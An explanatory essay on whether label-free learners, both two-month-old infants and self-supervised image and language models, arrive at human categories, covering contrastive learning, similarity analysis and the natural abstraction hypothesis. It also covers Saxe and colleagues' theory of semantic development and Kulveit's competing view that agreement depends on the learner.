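# Do learners without labels find human categories? Infants and self-supervised models compared

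## The question and how it can be tested

People sort what they see into categories such as animal, dog and labrador, and they teach each other many of these categories by name. Would a learner arrive at the same categories without that teaching? Psychologists study this question in infants who cannot yet speak, and computer scientists study it in artificial neural networks that learn from unlabeled images or text.

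*Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) compared infants with an image model that had learned from photographs without labels. Neither had ever had a category label it could use. The team scanned 101 awake two-month-olds as they looked at pictures from twelve categories, with three pictures in each. Pictures from the same category produced more similar activity in the infants' visual cortex than pictures from different categories did. In The Transmitter's *infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age*, O'Doherty gives the example of three different pictures of cats. The team also put the pictures through the model, and the pattern of similarities inside it resembled the pattern in the infants.

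This matters for artificial intelligence because people instruct AI systems using human categories. An instruction to keep the dog away from the road works as intended only if the system has something close to the human category of dog and applies it where people would. If the structure of the world leads very different learners to the same categories, as the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, then a capable system will probably acquire many human concepts even if nobody teaches them. If infants and models agree for a narrower reason, such as people having picked the photographs, they could disagree on cases nobody has tested. Cats are also an easy case because they have a characteristic appearance, which "harm" and "consent" lack.

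### Learning without labels

In supervised learning, a network trains on labeled examples. ImageNet, the standard set of labeled images, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, 90 of which are dog breeds (Konkle and Alvarez, 2022, *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*). Infants don't get labels like these. In the lecture slides *Unsupervised Models of the Visual System*, Yamins (2025) grants that label-trained networks are an effective model of the visual system but calls them "obviously deeply wrong" as an account of learning, since no animal receives millions of labels.

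Unsupervised learning uses data without answers or category labels from a teacher. Self-supervised learning is a kind of unsupervised learning in which the training task comes from the data itself, such as predicting a hidden part or matching two views of one image. Nearly all the models discussed here are self-supervised, and most use one of two training tasks.

For images, the usual task is contrastive learning, which pulls matching pairs together in the model's internal space and pushes other pairs apart. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes a version called SimCLR. Suppose a batch contains two photographs, one of a cat and one of a truck, although real batches hold hundreds or thousands. The program makes two altered copies, or views, of each photograph by cropping it at random, distorting its colours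 and blurring it. The network then turns each of the four views into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. This list is the network's representation of the view. More generally, a representation is the pattern of activity that a stimulus produces in a network or a brain.

The program then scores how well the first cat view picks out its partner among the other three views:

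loss = −log [ exp(s_partner/τ) / Σ exp(s_k/τ) ]

Here s is the similarity between two lists of numbers (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they have nothing in common), the sum covers every view except the one in question, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. (SimCLR measures similarity after one more small transformation, which the researchers discard after training.) Suppose the first cat view has a similarity of 0.8 to the second cat view, and 0.3 and 0.1 to the two truck views. With τ at 0.5, the fraction is 4.95 / (4.95 + 1.82 + 1.22), or 0.62, and the loss is 0.48. The training procedure calculates how each connection weight in the network contributed to that loss, then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss. If the similarities move to 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the loss falls to 0.31. Training repeats this for every view in every batch.

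Nothing in the step refers to cats. A large batch may well contain a photograph of a second cat, and the loss pushes that cat away just as it does the truck. Konkle and Alvarez argue that cats still end up together because the statistics of natural images, together with a general-purpose network architecture, place views of similar things near each other, even when the network is trained only to tell every image from every other. Their model, which O'Doherty and colleagues used for the comparison with infants, takes five views of each image, moves them towards their average, and moves them away from the 4,096 most recent images.

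People do influence this step by choosing the alterations. Chen and colleagues found that no single alteration was enough for good representations. They suspected that crops of one photograph have such a similar spread of colours that a network can match them by colour and learn little else. Distorting the colours makes that harder, but whoever chooses this alteration has decided, before training starts, that changing a thing's colour doesn't make it a different thing.

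For text, the usual task is to predict the next word, which requires no labeling because the next word is already in the text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The text continues with "all", so the loss is −log 0.44, or 0.82. If it had continued with "that", the loss would have been 2.53. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make "all" more probable after those words, then moves one word along, using the true text so far as input, whatever the model predicted.

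A model can learn about categories by predicting words. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a sentence lists roses, dahlias and peonies and ends in "flowers". To predict the last word well, a model needs something like the knowledge that all three are flowers. But "flowers" is a human category, and a human wrote the sentence. Text has no labels in the technical sense, but it is full of category names, so a language model is much weaker evidence than an image model that learners can find human categories without labels.

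### Categories and their levels

A category is a group of things that have something in common. Alessandroni and Rodríguez (2020), in *The development of categorisation and conceptual thinking in early childhood*, define a concept as a representation of such a group. Vision researchers often use "category" more narrowly. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* defines a visual category as a set of items that share visual features in a typical arrangement, as corridors share floors, walls and ceilings. Developmental psychologists tend to want a category to support inferences as well. Westermann and Mareschal (2014), in *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization*, hold that categories are useful because of what they allow a child to infer. A child who recognises a strange animal as a dog will expect it to bark and perhaps to chase cars. An infant or a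 model that groups dogs by fur and four legs has a visual category of dogs, but the grouping does not show that it can infer that a dog will bark. Most of the evidence concerns visual categories.

Categories are also nested. Animal is a category at the global level (some papers write "superordinate"), dog at the basic level and labrador at the subordinate level. A learner can match human categories at one level but not at another, so the claim that a model has human categories means little unless the level is stated.

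The animacy distinction, between living, self-moving things and inanimate ones, sits above all three levels. In pictures, it depends partly on appearance. O'Doherty and colleagues found that visual cortex responses to a rubber duck grouped with responses to animals in every age group they scanned, including adults.

### Reading categories from a learner that cannot report them

Infants cannot say which things they consider alike, but they tend to look longer at what is new to them. Psychologists therefore show an infant a series of pictures from one category, such as cats, and then a new cat beside a dog. If the infant has formed a category that includes the new cat but not the dog, it should look longer at the dog. Westermann and Mareschal cite a classic study in which three- to four-month-olds, after seeing a series of cat pictures, looked longer at dogs, horses and humans than at new cats.

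The usual score is the time spent looking at the new category divided by the total looking time. An infant who looks at the dog for 12 seconds and the cat for 8 scores 0.6. Researchers compare the average over many infants with 0.5, which would mean no preference. Alessandroni and Rodríguez describe two further checks, which establish that infants can tell the cats apart and that they do not simply prefer dogs.

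The score does not distinguish a category the infant already had from one formed during the few minutes of the experiment. Westermann and Mareschal report that results vary with the pictures used, their order, and whether the family keeps a cat or dog. Tests for older infants are meant to measure what the child already knows. In sequential touching, for instance, an experimenter sets out a mixture of toys and records whether the child touches several animals in a row more often than expected by chance.

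Representational similarity analysis works on both networks and brains, unlike looking times, which cannot be taken from a network, because it compares two systems by checking whether they treat the same pairs of stimuli as alike. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes three steps. Researchers first record the pattern of activity that each picture produces in each system. They then calculate a dissimilarity for every pair of pictures, commonly one minus the correlation between their two patterns, so patterns that correlate at 0.8 have a dissimilarity of 0.2. Finally, they correlate the dissimilarities from one system with those from the other. Because the method compares only dissimilarities, researchers don't need to know which spot in a brain corresponds to which unit in a network.

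Four pictures, one each of a white cat, a brown cat, a brown dog and a white truck, make six pairs. The numbers below are invented.

| Pair | Infant brain | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White cat, brown cat | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| White cat, dog | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Brown cat, dog | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Dog, truck | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Brown cat, truck | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| White cat, truck | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

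The six pairs in each column can be ranked from most to least alike. Reading down, the infant's ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and the trained model's are 1, 3, 2, 4, 6, 5. The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair and n is the number of pairs. Four pairs differ by one rank each, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. The untrained model's ranks are 4, 3, 2, 5, 6, 1, with the white cat and the white truck as the most alike pair, so Σd² is 38 and the correlation with the infant is −0.09.

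A high correlation of this kind shows that two systems share a pattern of similarities, but that pattern may not reflect categories. If both systems responded only to colour, they would agree perfectly. To test for a category, researchers write down the dissimilarities it predicts (here 0 for two animals, 1 for an animal and a truck) and correlate them with those measured in the brain or the model. O'Doherty and colleagues did this while controlling statistically for the size, elongation, colour and compactness of the pictured objects. They also used 36 pictures, which give 630 pairs, whereas a correlation across only six pairs could easily be high by chance.

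### What a probe finds and what a cluster finds

Two other methods look for categories inside a model directly, and people often report their results as though they meant the same thing.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train, with labels, on a frozen model's representations. It is fitted to separate one category, such as cats, from everything else with a flat boundary. Probes are the standard way to grade image models that learn without labels. SimCLR reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, matching a supervised network of a standard design. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that self-supervised models have since reached the same plateau as the best supervised ones.

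Clustering uses no labels. One method, k-means, divides the points into k groups so that each point lies as close as possible to the average of its group. Another method starts by joining the two closest items and keeps joining whatever is closest next. With the infant column above, it joins the two cats first, then adds the dog, and then the truck, which gives a small hierarchy of cat, animal and thing. With the untrained column, it joins the white cat to the truck and the brown cat to the dog.

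A probe therefore shows what a person with labels can read out of a model, while clustering shows what the model groups by itself. Kriegeskorte and Kievit illustrate the difference with two imaginary arrangements of points. In one, all the items form a single cloud that a straight line happens to divide by category. In the other, the categories form two separate clouds. A probe scores perfectly on both, but only in the second has the learner set the categories apart so that someone without the labels would find them. In a 128-dimensional space, a flat boundary can almost always split a hundred points into any two groups, even groups chosen by coin toss. Testing the probe on new pictures guards against this, but the labels still determine which boundary it looks for.

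Later stages of a brain or a program can use information that a probe extracts with a simple readout, and for many engineering purposes that is enough. But a successful probe does not show that a learner arrived at the human category unprompted, so clustering should weigh more on that question.

Clustering has weaknesses too. Someone has to choose k, the number of clusters, and the choice can change the result: with k at 2 the trained model's four pictures fall into animals and truck, and with k at 3 into cats, dog and truck. Yamins's slides list k as the method's only parameter that comes from supervision. As a compromise, Konkle and Alvarez used labels to score the model but not to train anything. They gave each image the most common label among its 200 nearest neighbours, with closer neighbours counting for more. Their label-free model got 37.3% of images right this way, against 58.8%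 for a network of the same architecture trained on labels. On probes, by contrast, the best label-free models have caught up with label-trained ones.

### Four conditions for a pass

If a learner without labels shows some sign of a human category, the result should meet four conditions before anyone concludes that unsupervised learners recover the categories people use.

The learner's categories must match human ones at a stated level of the hierarchy, and the match must remain after controlling for simpler similarities such as colour and outline.

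They also have to exceed an untrained baseline, the score that raw pixels or a randomly initialised network gets on the same measure. Konkle and Alvarez's network scored 3.5% before any training, so learning accounts for about 34 of its 37 points. But when the same researchers compared networks with activity in the early visual areas of adult brains, untrained networks did about as well as trained ones. A study that left out the untrained networks would have attributed an effect of the architecture to learning. Nobody can run the equivalent check on infants, because evolution and months in the womb have already shaped even a newborn's brain.

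A third requirement is that the categories recur across learners that differ in important ways. Two networks with the same architecture, training task and photographs will agree about a good deal, so their agreement is weak evidence about the world. Konkle and Alvarez went some way towards a stronger test by training separate copies of their model on objects, scenes and faces, though they kept the task and architecture the same. The fit to human brain activity barely changed, except that the model trained only on faces did clearly worse on one of their two sets of pictures.

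Finally, the categories must not have entered the data through human choices. "Unlabelled" data fails this condition more often than the others. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) describes how the makers of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, assembled its training set. They started with seed images from ImageNet and other curated collections, searched 1.2 billion web images for similar ones, and ended with 142 million images. The model received no labels, but people had built ImageNet around named categories, and the search carried those categories into the data. Siméoni and colleagues mixed ImageNet images directly into DINOv3's training data. The infant study has a similar weakness in its test pictures, which the team selected partly because they produced strong and clearly separable responses in adult brains.

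No study can fully meet this last condition, because somebody always chooses the data, the alterations or the test pictures. But researchers can change these choices and see whether the category still appears. A category that appears with ImageNet photographs but not with video from a camera on a child's head probably depended partly on the photographers' choices.

If a category does meet the conditions, there are four competing explanations for why. The first is that animals really do resemble one another more than they resemble trucks, in so many respects that any competent learner will find the division. The second is that brains and networks agree because they solve similar tasks under similar limits, and a learner with other tasks or limits would divide things differently. The third is that infants sort animals from objects early because evolution prepared their brains to do so. The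 fourth is that the names for things in a language pull the categories of children, and of models trained on human text, towards the ones that speakers already share.

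## The case that the world fixes the categories

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), has given the most developed version of the view that the world itself fixes our categories.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth starts by observing that most detail doesn't matter at a distance. A gear contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the angle through which the gear has turned. Wentworth uses "abstraction" to mean a summary like that angle, which keeps the information that is relevant elsewhere and drops the rest.

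The hypothesis makes three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, everything about the system that matters far away from it fits in a much smaller summary. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of learners arrive at approximately the same summaries.

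Convergence could be true without human-compatibility. If a dozen very different networks watched the same video and all formed the same categories, but nobody had a word for any of them, that would support convergence and count against human-compatibility. Anyone who hopes that an AI system will pick up human concepts unprompted needs both claims to be true.

In Wentworth's view, a mind's experience and interests determine which abstractions it uses from those the world makes available. People who have spent their lives on a tropical island probably have no concept of snow, but Wentworth expects them to recognise it as a distinct kind of thing as soon as they see some. Wentworth also expects the available abstractions to be roughly discrete. A mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but there is no smooth range of slightly different tree concepts it could have instead. If there were,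 two minds could agree about every familiar tree and still disagree about an unfamiliar one.

The view extends to categories that people created. Minivans and pickup trucks form two clusters because manufacturers build many of each and few vehicles in between. The clusters would change if manufacturers built vehicles to fill the gap, but not if an observer decided to look at the existing vehicles differently. Wentworth treats laws the same way, since changing them means changing how a lot of police officers and judges behave. Wentworth is less sure about human values. The things people care about, such as trees and other people, are good candidates for natural abstractions, but the values themselves differ a good deal between cultures.

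Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point to three kinds of agreement as evidence for this view. People understand one another's words, researchers find human-interpretable concepts inside neural networks, and networks trained separately seem to converge on similar representations (the subject of the "Platonic representation hypothesis"). They conclude that convergence is largely the default, but that there is no theory yet of when to expect it. *Natural abstractions*, a profile of the research area, estimates that only the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers are working on one.

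### The argument from word learning

Wentworth and Lorell's main argument about humans is that a child often learns roughly what a new word means from a handful of examples, and sometimes from one. They calculate how surprising this is in an earlier essay, *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*.

For example, if a picture has three pixels, each black or white, there are 2^3 = 8 possible pictures. A category gives a yes or a no for each picture, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible categories. Each new labeled picture eliminates half of the remaining categories. After seven labeled pictures, two categories remain, and they differ only on the eighth picture. A learner that gave all 256 categories equal weight would have to see every picture with its label, and could never generalise.

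Suppose each image a child sees contains a million bits. There are 2^1,000,000 possible images and 2^(2^1,000,000) possible yes-or-no categories. Each label supplies at most one bit, so a child who considered every category would need about 2^1,000,000 labeled images to identify the right one. That number has roughly 301,000 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

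Real children must therefore consider a far smaller set of candidates. If a child had 1,000 candidate categories and each example eliminated half of those remaining, ten examples would be enough. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that children narrow down a word's possible meanings almost entirely before they hear the word.

On this view, a child learns categories and their names in two stages. First, the child watches the world and sorts what it sees into clusters, without words. Then somebody points at an animal and says "dog", and the child attaches the word to the cluster that the animal already belongs to. If the clusters hardly overlap, one labeled example per cluster is enough.

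The first stage is unsupervised learning, so infants and self-supervised models are directly relevant to the argument. If the argument is right, infants should have many of their categories before they learn the words for them.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it shows only that something narrows the candidates, and that something may not be the structure of the world. A child born with a tendency to group things that move by themselves would also start with far fewer than 2^(2^1,000,000) options, as would a child whose visual system detected only outlines. Since all children have human brains, we can't tell from their agreement about "dog" how much of the narrowing is due to the world.

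The argument also doesn't address how a learner knows which level of category a name refers to. When someone points at a labrador and names it, the example belongs equally to the categories animal, dog and labrador, so it doesn't show which one is meant. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this difficulty by assuming that clusters hardly overlap, but in a hierarchy each narrower category lies entirely within the broader ones.

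### What makes a category natural

The two stages can support a shared language only if different people find the same clusters in the first stage. Wentworth and Lorell try to state the conditions under which they would have to.

The argument involves two learners, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. Each model contains observables, such as the head and the hindquarters of an animal, and latents, which are variables that the model uses to explain the observables but that nobody observes directly. The kind of animal would be a latent. A latent Λ is a natural latent for two observables, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions.

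The first is mediation. Once Λ is known, X₁ carries no further information about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Suppose an animal's head helps you predict its hindquarters only by showing what kind of animal it is. Then the kind accounts for the whole correlation between the two parts.

The second is redundancy. Either observable alone is enough to work out Λ, give or take a small error ε:

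H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The kind of animal is redundant if you can recognise it from the head alone and also from the hindquarters alone.

A cleaner example is 1,000 rolls of a biased die, split into two batches of 500. The bias mediates between the batches, because once you know it, you can learn nothing more about the second batch from the first. It is also approximately redundant, because you can estimate it well from either batch alone. Three flips of a biased coin have no natural latent, because you can learn very little about the bias from a single flip. The theory applies only where natural latents exist, and many parts of the world may be like the three flips.

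Another assumption is agreement on observables. Alice and Bob must assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe about X₁ and X₂, although they may explain those observations with quite different latents.

Under these assumptions, Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's latent determines Alice's if Alice's is natural and Bob's mediates between the same observables. Alice can recover her latent from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, so X₁ and X₂ share the information in it. Bob's latent accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ share, so it must contain that information too.

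The proof allows for errors, as an example with a coin shows. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, so seeing it leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. By the theorem, someone who knew only the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

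They also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. It counts as a mediator because, once X₁ is known, X₂ gives no further information about it. If Alice's latent is to follow from whatever Bob uses, it must therefore follow from X₁ alone and, by the same reasoning, from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem's guarantee is modest, since it holds even for lazy Bob, who has memorised the animal's head and formed no category. Alice's category can still be computed from what he has memorised. A successful linear probe likewise shows only that a category can be computed from a network's representations. Alice's and Bob's categories match one to one only if both use natural latents.

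Wentworth and Lorell give two intuitive reasons to think that learners will often converge on natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for everything the observables share, so a learner with limited capacity saves space by using it. It is also the largest summary that a learner can recover from any one observable, so it remains useful when part of the scene is hidden. Both reasons are plausible and fit brains and networks, but nobody has yet turned them into a proof that learners of some specified type will form these categories.

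Real categories also fit the two conditions imperfectly. Dogs come in breeds, so even when you know that an animal is a dog, you can still partly predict its tail from its head. This means "dog" doesn't fully satisfy mediation. "Labrador" does better on mediation but worse on redundancy, because few people could name the breed from the tail alone. Whether "dog" counts as natural depends on how much error you allow, and the theory doesn't include a threshold.

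The theorem also assumes that learners agree in their expectations about what they will see next. A two-month-old has seen a few rooms and a few faces, while a network may have seen a million photographs but never anything moving. Their expectations must differ enormously, so the theorem doesn't apply to them as it stands. If they still form the same categories, either a weaker form of agreement is enough or something else is responsible.

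### Two clusterings of the same flowers

In the same essay, Wentworth and Lorell tested the idea on a well-known dataset of about 150 irises from three species. The data give the length and width of each flower's sepals and petals. The program did not use the species names.

Wentworth and Lorell fitted a mixture of Gaussians, a standard clustering method. It starts from a guess about where the clusters are. It then calculates the probability that each flower belongs to each cluster, moves and reshapes the clusters to fit their probable members, and repeats these steps until little changes. Different starting guesses can lead to different clusters. Wentworth and Lorell ran the program twice from different starting guesses and called the runs Alice and Bob.

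Mediation held exactly in both runs, because their version of the method assumes that the four measurements vary independently within a cluster. For redundancy, they asked how much information about a flower's cluster was lost when they ignored one of its four measurements. (This is less demanding than the condition above, under which each measurement would have to identify the cluster alone.)

| Measurement ignored | Bits lost, Alice | Bits lost, Bob |
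|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| Sepal width | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Petal length | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| Petal width | 0.089 | 0.177 |

Petal width mattered most, but no single measurement was essential. They used these losses, plus a small allowance for flowers whose cluster was already uncertain, to calculate that Bob's label should leave at most 0.366 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, and Alice's at most 0.444 bits about Bob's.

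They then measured the uncertainty directly. Alice's labels carried 1.570 bits and Bob's 1.571, close to the 1.585 bits of three equally common clusters. Knowing the label from one run left 0.222 bits of uncertainty about the label from the other, so each run's label gave about 86% of the information in the other's.

So the two runs mostly found the same clusters, and the theory's limits held. This is weak evidence about the world, though, because Alice and Bob used the same method on the same flowers and differed only in their starting points. The calculated limits also assume that the two runs make identical predictions about new flowers. The predictions differed, and Wentworth and Lorell say they don't yet know how to allow for that. They also didn't compare the clusters with the three species, so the exercise doesn't test whether the clusters match human categories.

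The largest omission is the choice of features. Both runs used the same four measurements, which a person had chosen and taken. The clusters might have been quite different if that person had recorded flower colour, height and date of picking instead. Infants and image models get no list of measurements. They have to work out which aspects of a scene are worth tracking, and this may be most of the problem. SimCLR's designers solved part of it for their network when they chose to distort colours.

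Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this gap. To close it, they would need a set of features that different learners also converge on, and that convergence may require agreement about something more basic. Wentworth is willing to start from the assumption that learners share a sense of which things are near each other in space and time.

They use a teacup to sketch how one might build up from there. The cup's shape stays the same over time, so you can recover it from any moment. If the cup moves about enough, its current shape is also the only thing about it that helps to predict its state much later. Shape is therefore a natural latent over time. By similar reasoning, the cup's path is a natural latent over its parts, since they all move together. Nouns such as "teacup" might then refer to clusters of shapes, and verbs or phrases such as "free fall" to clusters of paths. But the sketch doesn't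 supply the features of shapes needed to sort cups from bowls, and it handles only one object at a time.

Wentworth gives another answer, based on redundancy. Dogs resemble one another in face, fur, bark and genome, so you will find roughly the same cluster whichever of these you use. If a category is natural, the choice of features shouldn't matter much, as long as you use many varied ones.

I think this reply is right in principle, but experiments still have to settle the hard part. Someone who proposes face, fur, bark and genome as features already knows what a dog is, but a newborn doesn't and might attend to brightness, size and location instead. If the reply is right, learners with very different inputs, and very different ways of altering or hiding those inputs, will still end up with the same groups.

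### Why broad distinctions come first

Natural latents offer a reason for two learners to share a category, but they don't explain why categories nest or why a learner might find "animal" before "dog". In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) derive both the nesting and the order from the statistics of the environment.

Their network receives the identity of an item, such as a canary, and predicts the item's properties. It has two layers of connection weights and is linear, meaning that each layer only multiplies and adds. Training presents one item at a time and gradually reduces the squared error of the predictions. The network receives no category labels such as "animal".

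Saxe and colleagues use a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose as their example. The properties below differ slightly from theirs to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

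Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits such a table into modes. Each mode has a contrast between items, the properties that go with that contrast, and a strength, s, that reflects how much of the table the mode accounts for. Here the strongest mode covers what all four items have in common (s = 2.65). The contrast between the two animals and the two plants is second (s = 1.73), and the contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose are weakest (s = 1 each). The animal–plant contrast is stronger than the canary–salmon contrast because it involves all four items and six of the seven properties, rather than two items and two properties.

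Saxe and colleagues show that, if the weights start out very small, the network learns a mode in a time of about

t = (τ/s) · ln(s/ε)

where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the small starting strength. With τ at 1 and ε at 0.01, the network learns what all four items share by time 2.1, the difference between animals and plants by 3.0, and the two finer differences by 4.6. Between 3.0 and 4.6 there is a period in which it separates animals from plants but barely distinguishes a canary from a salmon.

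The delay comes from having two layers. Each layer learns only as fast as the other passes the signal on, so a mode grows slowly at first and then faster as it gets larger. Stronger modes speed up sooner. In a network with one layer, the time is τ · ln(s/ε), which gives 5.2 for the animal–plant contrast and 4.6 for the finer ones. The network therefore learns all the modes at about the same time, with no clear progression from broad to fine.

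The theory also predicts that some mistakes will grow before they disappear. When the two-layer network has learned only what all four items share, its estimate that a salmon flies is 0.25, since one item in four does. Once it has learned to separate animals from plants, the estimate rises to 0.5, since one of the two animals flies. It falls to 0 only when the network separates the salmon from the canary. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children's belief that worms have bones, though no child has seen a worm with bones.

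The result extends beyond the four-item example. Saxe and colleagues generated data from a branching tree, with properties passing down the branches and occasionally changing, roughly as in evolution. The broader divisions of the tree again had the larger strengths, so the network learned them first. Psychologists have long argued that infants' categories develop in the same order.

Saxe and colleagues also calculate which categories a network can learn at all. Suppose a category consists of K_o items that tend to share K_f features, hidden among N_o items and N_f features in total. Its coherence is

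C = SNR · K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more often the features occur inside the category than outside it. It equals 1 if, for instance, each feature occurs 60% of the time inside and 20% outside. If the category's coherence, C, is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn it. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. A category of 30 items and 30 features has a coherence of 0.71, so the network doesn't learn it.

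This is probably the clearest meaning anyone has given to the idea that the world fixes the categories. For this type of network, the statistics of the environment determine which categories there are to find, how strong each one is and in what order they appear. The statistics also determine which level of category is strongest. In most tree-shaped data it is the broadest level, but it is the basic level if the members of different basic-level categories are sufficiently unlike one another.

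However, these statistics come from a table that somebody filled in. The network gets no category labels, but training corrects its answers about properties such as "moves" and "has roots", so this isn't unsupervised learning by the definition used here. A child can see a canary fly without a teacher, but to record the event as "flies", in the same row as every other flying thing, the child must already have a concept of flying.

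The choice of rows can also change the result. Suppose "moves" is replaced with "is yellow", which is true of the canary and the rose, and "has roots" with "is longer than a hand", which is true of the salmon and the oak. The arithmetic is the same, but the network now learns first to separate the canary and the rose from the salmon and the oak. Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can reply that such replacements couldn't continue over thousands of properties, because animals have far more in common with one another than yellow things do. That is very likely true of the properties biologists would list, but the theory doesn't establish whether it is true of the light that reaches an infant's eye or the pixels in a photograph.

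In this theory, learners that share an environment can still represent it differently. Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same data. Pairs that started with small weights ended with nearly identical patterns of similarity between items, although their individual units responded differently. When the starting weights were large, the two networks learned to give the same answers but had different internal patterns of similarity. The patterns match when learning finds the smallest weights that can perform the task. Saxe and colleagues speculate that human and monkey brains resemble each other because both come close to this minimum in a common environment. If so, the world fixes the categories only for learners whose weights are close to the smallest possible.

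### Matching concepts without names

In Wentworth and Lorell's account, a child still needs somebody to point at one dog. In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019), Brett Roads and Bradley Love explore whether a learner could do without even this help. They propose that each concept has a characteristic pattern of similarities to all the others. "Cat" is close to "dog", further from "horse" and a long way from "truck". If a learner builds one system of concepts from what it sees and another from what it hears or reads, the same pattern should appear in both, and the learner can pair the concepts by matching the patterns.

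The four pictures from the earlier comparison of an infant's brain with a trained model show how this works. If we remove the names from the model's side, we have four anonymous items and the dissimilarities between them. There are 24 ways to pair these items with the infant's white cat, brown cat, dog and truck. For each pairing, we calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of dissimilarities, and we keep the pairing with the highest correlation.

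The pairing with the highest correlation, a perfect 1, matches the truck with the truck and the dog with the dog but swaps the two cats. The true pairing has a correlation of only 0.89. Without labels, similarity was enough to identify the truck and the dog, but not the two cats, which are the hardest items to tell apart.

With four concepts, each can be recognised only by its similarities to three others. With 400, each would have 399 such similarities, and a mistaken pairing would disturb many more of them. Roads and Love therefore argue that alignment becomes easier as the number of concepts and systems grows. Learning from labels becomes harder as concepts are added, because each one requires new examples. Roads and Love also report that the concepts children acquire early form systems that are especially easy to align.

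If two systems align well, they probably got their structure from a common source. Those who think the world fixes the categories take that source to be the world. But if one system learned from text and the other from photographs, the source may instead be the people who wrote the text and took the photographs.

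## The case that agreement depends on the learner

Learners may also agree because they are alike. In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit accepts that different systems often arrive at the same concepts, but attributes this to the conditions they share: similar data, similar limits, similar tasks and a small range of workable solutions. If those conditions change, the agreement may disappear.

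### Sharks, dolphins and squid

Kulveit draws an analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar bodies, although their ancestors looked nothing alike, because all three had to swim fast without wasting energy. Biologists call this shape convergent but also contingent on having a backbone, since squid and octopuses hunt in the same water without one and look quite different.

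Kulveit adds that the backbone evolved only once. A contributor to the discussion of *Contingency*, an essay on the same idea, concedes that this alone is weak evidence that it was an accident. The case is stronger when biologists know of a chance event that changed the outcome, such as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs and made room for mammals.

Almost all learners share certain conditions. Computation always uses energy and memory, so every learner gains by compressing what it observes. An apple has around 10^25 degrees of freedom, but a learner that treats it as one object can often need only six numbers, for its position and momentum. Kulveit therefore expects almost any learner to have the idea of a body in space. All learners are also subject to the same physics. Fewer operate at the human scale of metres, seconds and kilograms, fewer still rely on vision, and the fewest learn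 from material that people produced.

Kulveit applies this to imaginary aliens. They would have concepts of arithmetic and approximate objects just from living in the same universe. If they were about our size and acted in similar surroundings, they would probably have concepts of containers, tools and markets too. Kulveit expects only aliens that had studied Earth or trained on human data to have concepts of apples, chairs and promises.

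On this view, agreement between similar learners doesn't show that a concept is part of the world. Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, reports that language models' representations are so alike that rotating and rescaling one model's representations nearly reproduces another's. Those models all learned from human text, so Kulveit would also expect this result. *An Ontology of Representations* goes further, arguing that current systems converge on the human-scale world "as filtered through human instruments and theories".

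The distinction affects what researchers can learn from networks. *The Plan*, an update on natural-abstraction research, describes a project to learn how networks represent patterns in their data, and then to look inside networks to learn about abstractions in the world. If Kulveit is right, some of what researchers find will be facts about the networks rather than about the world.

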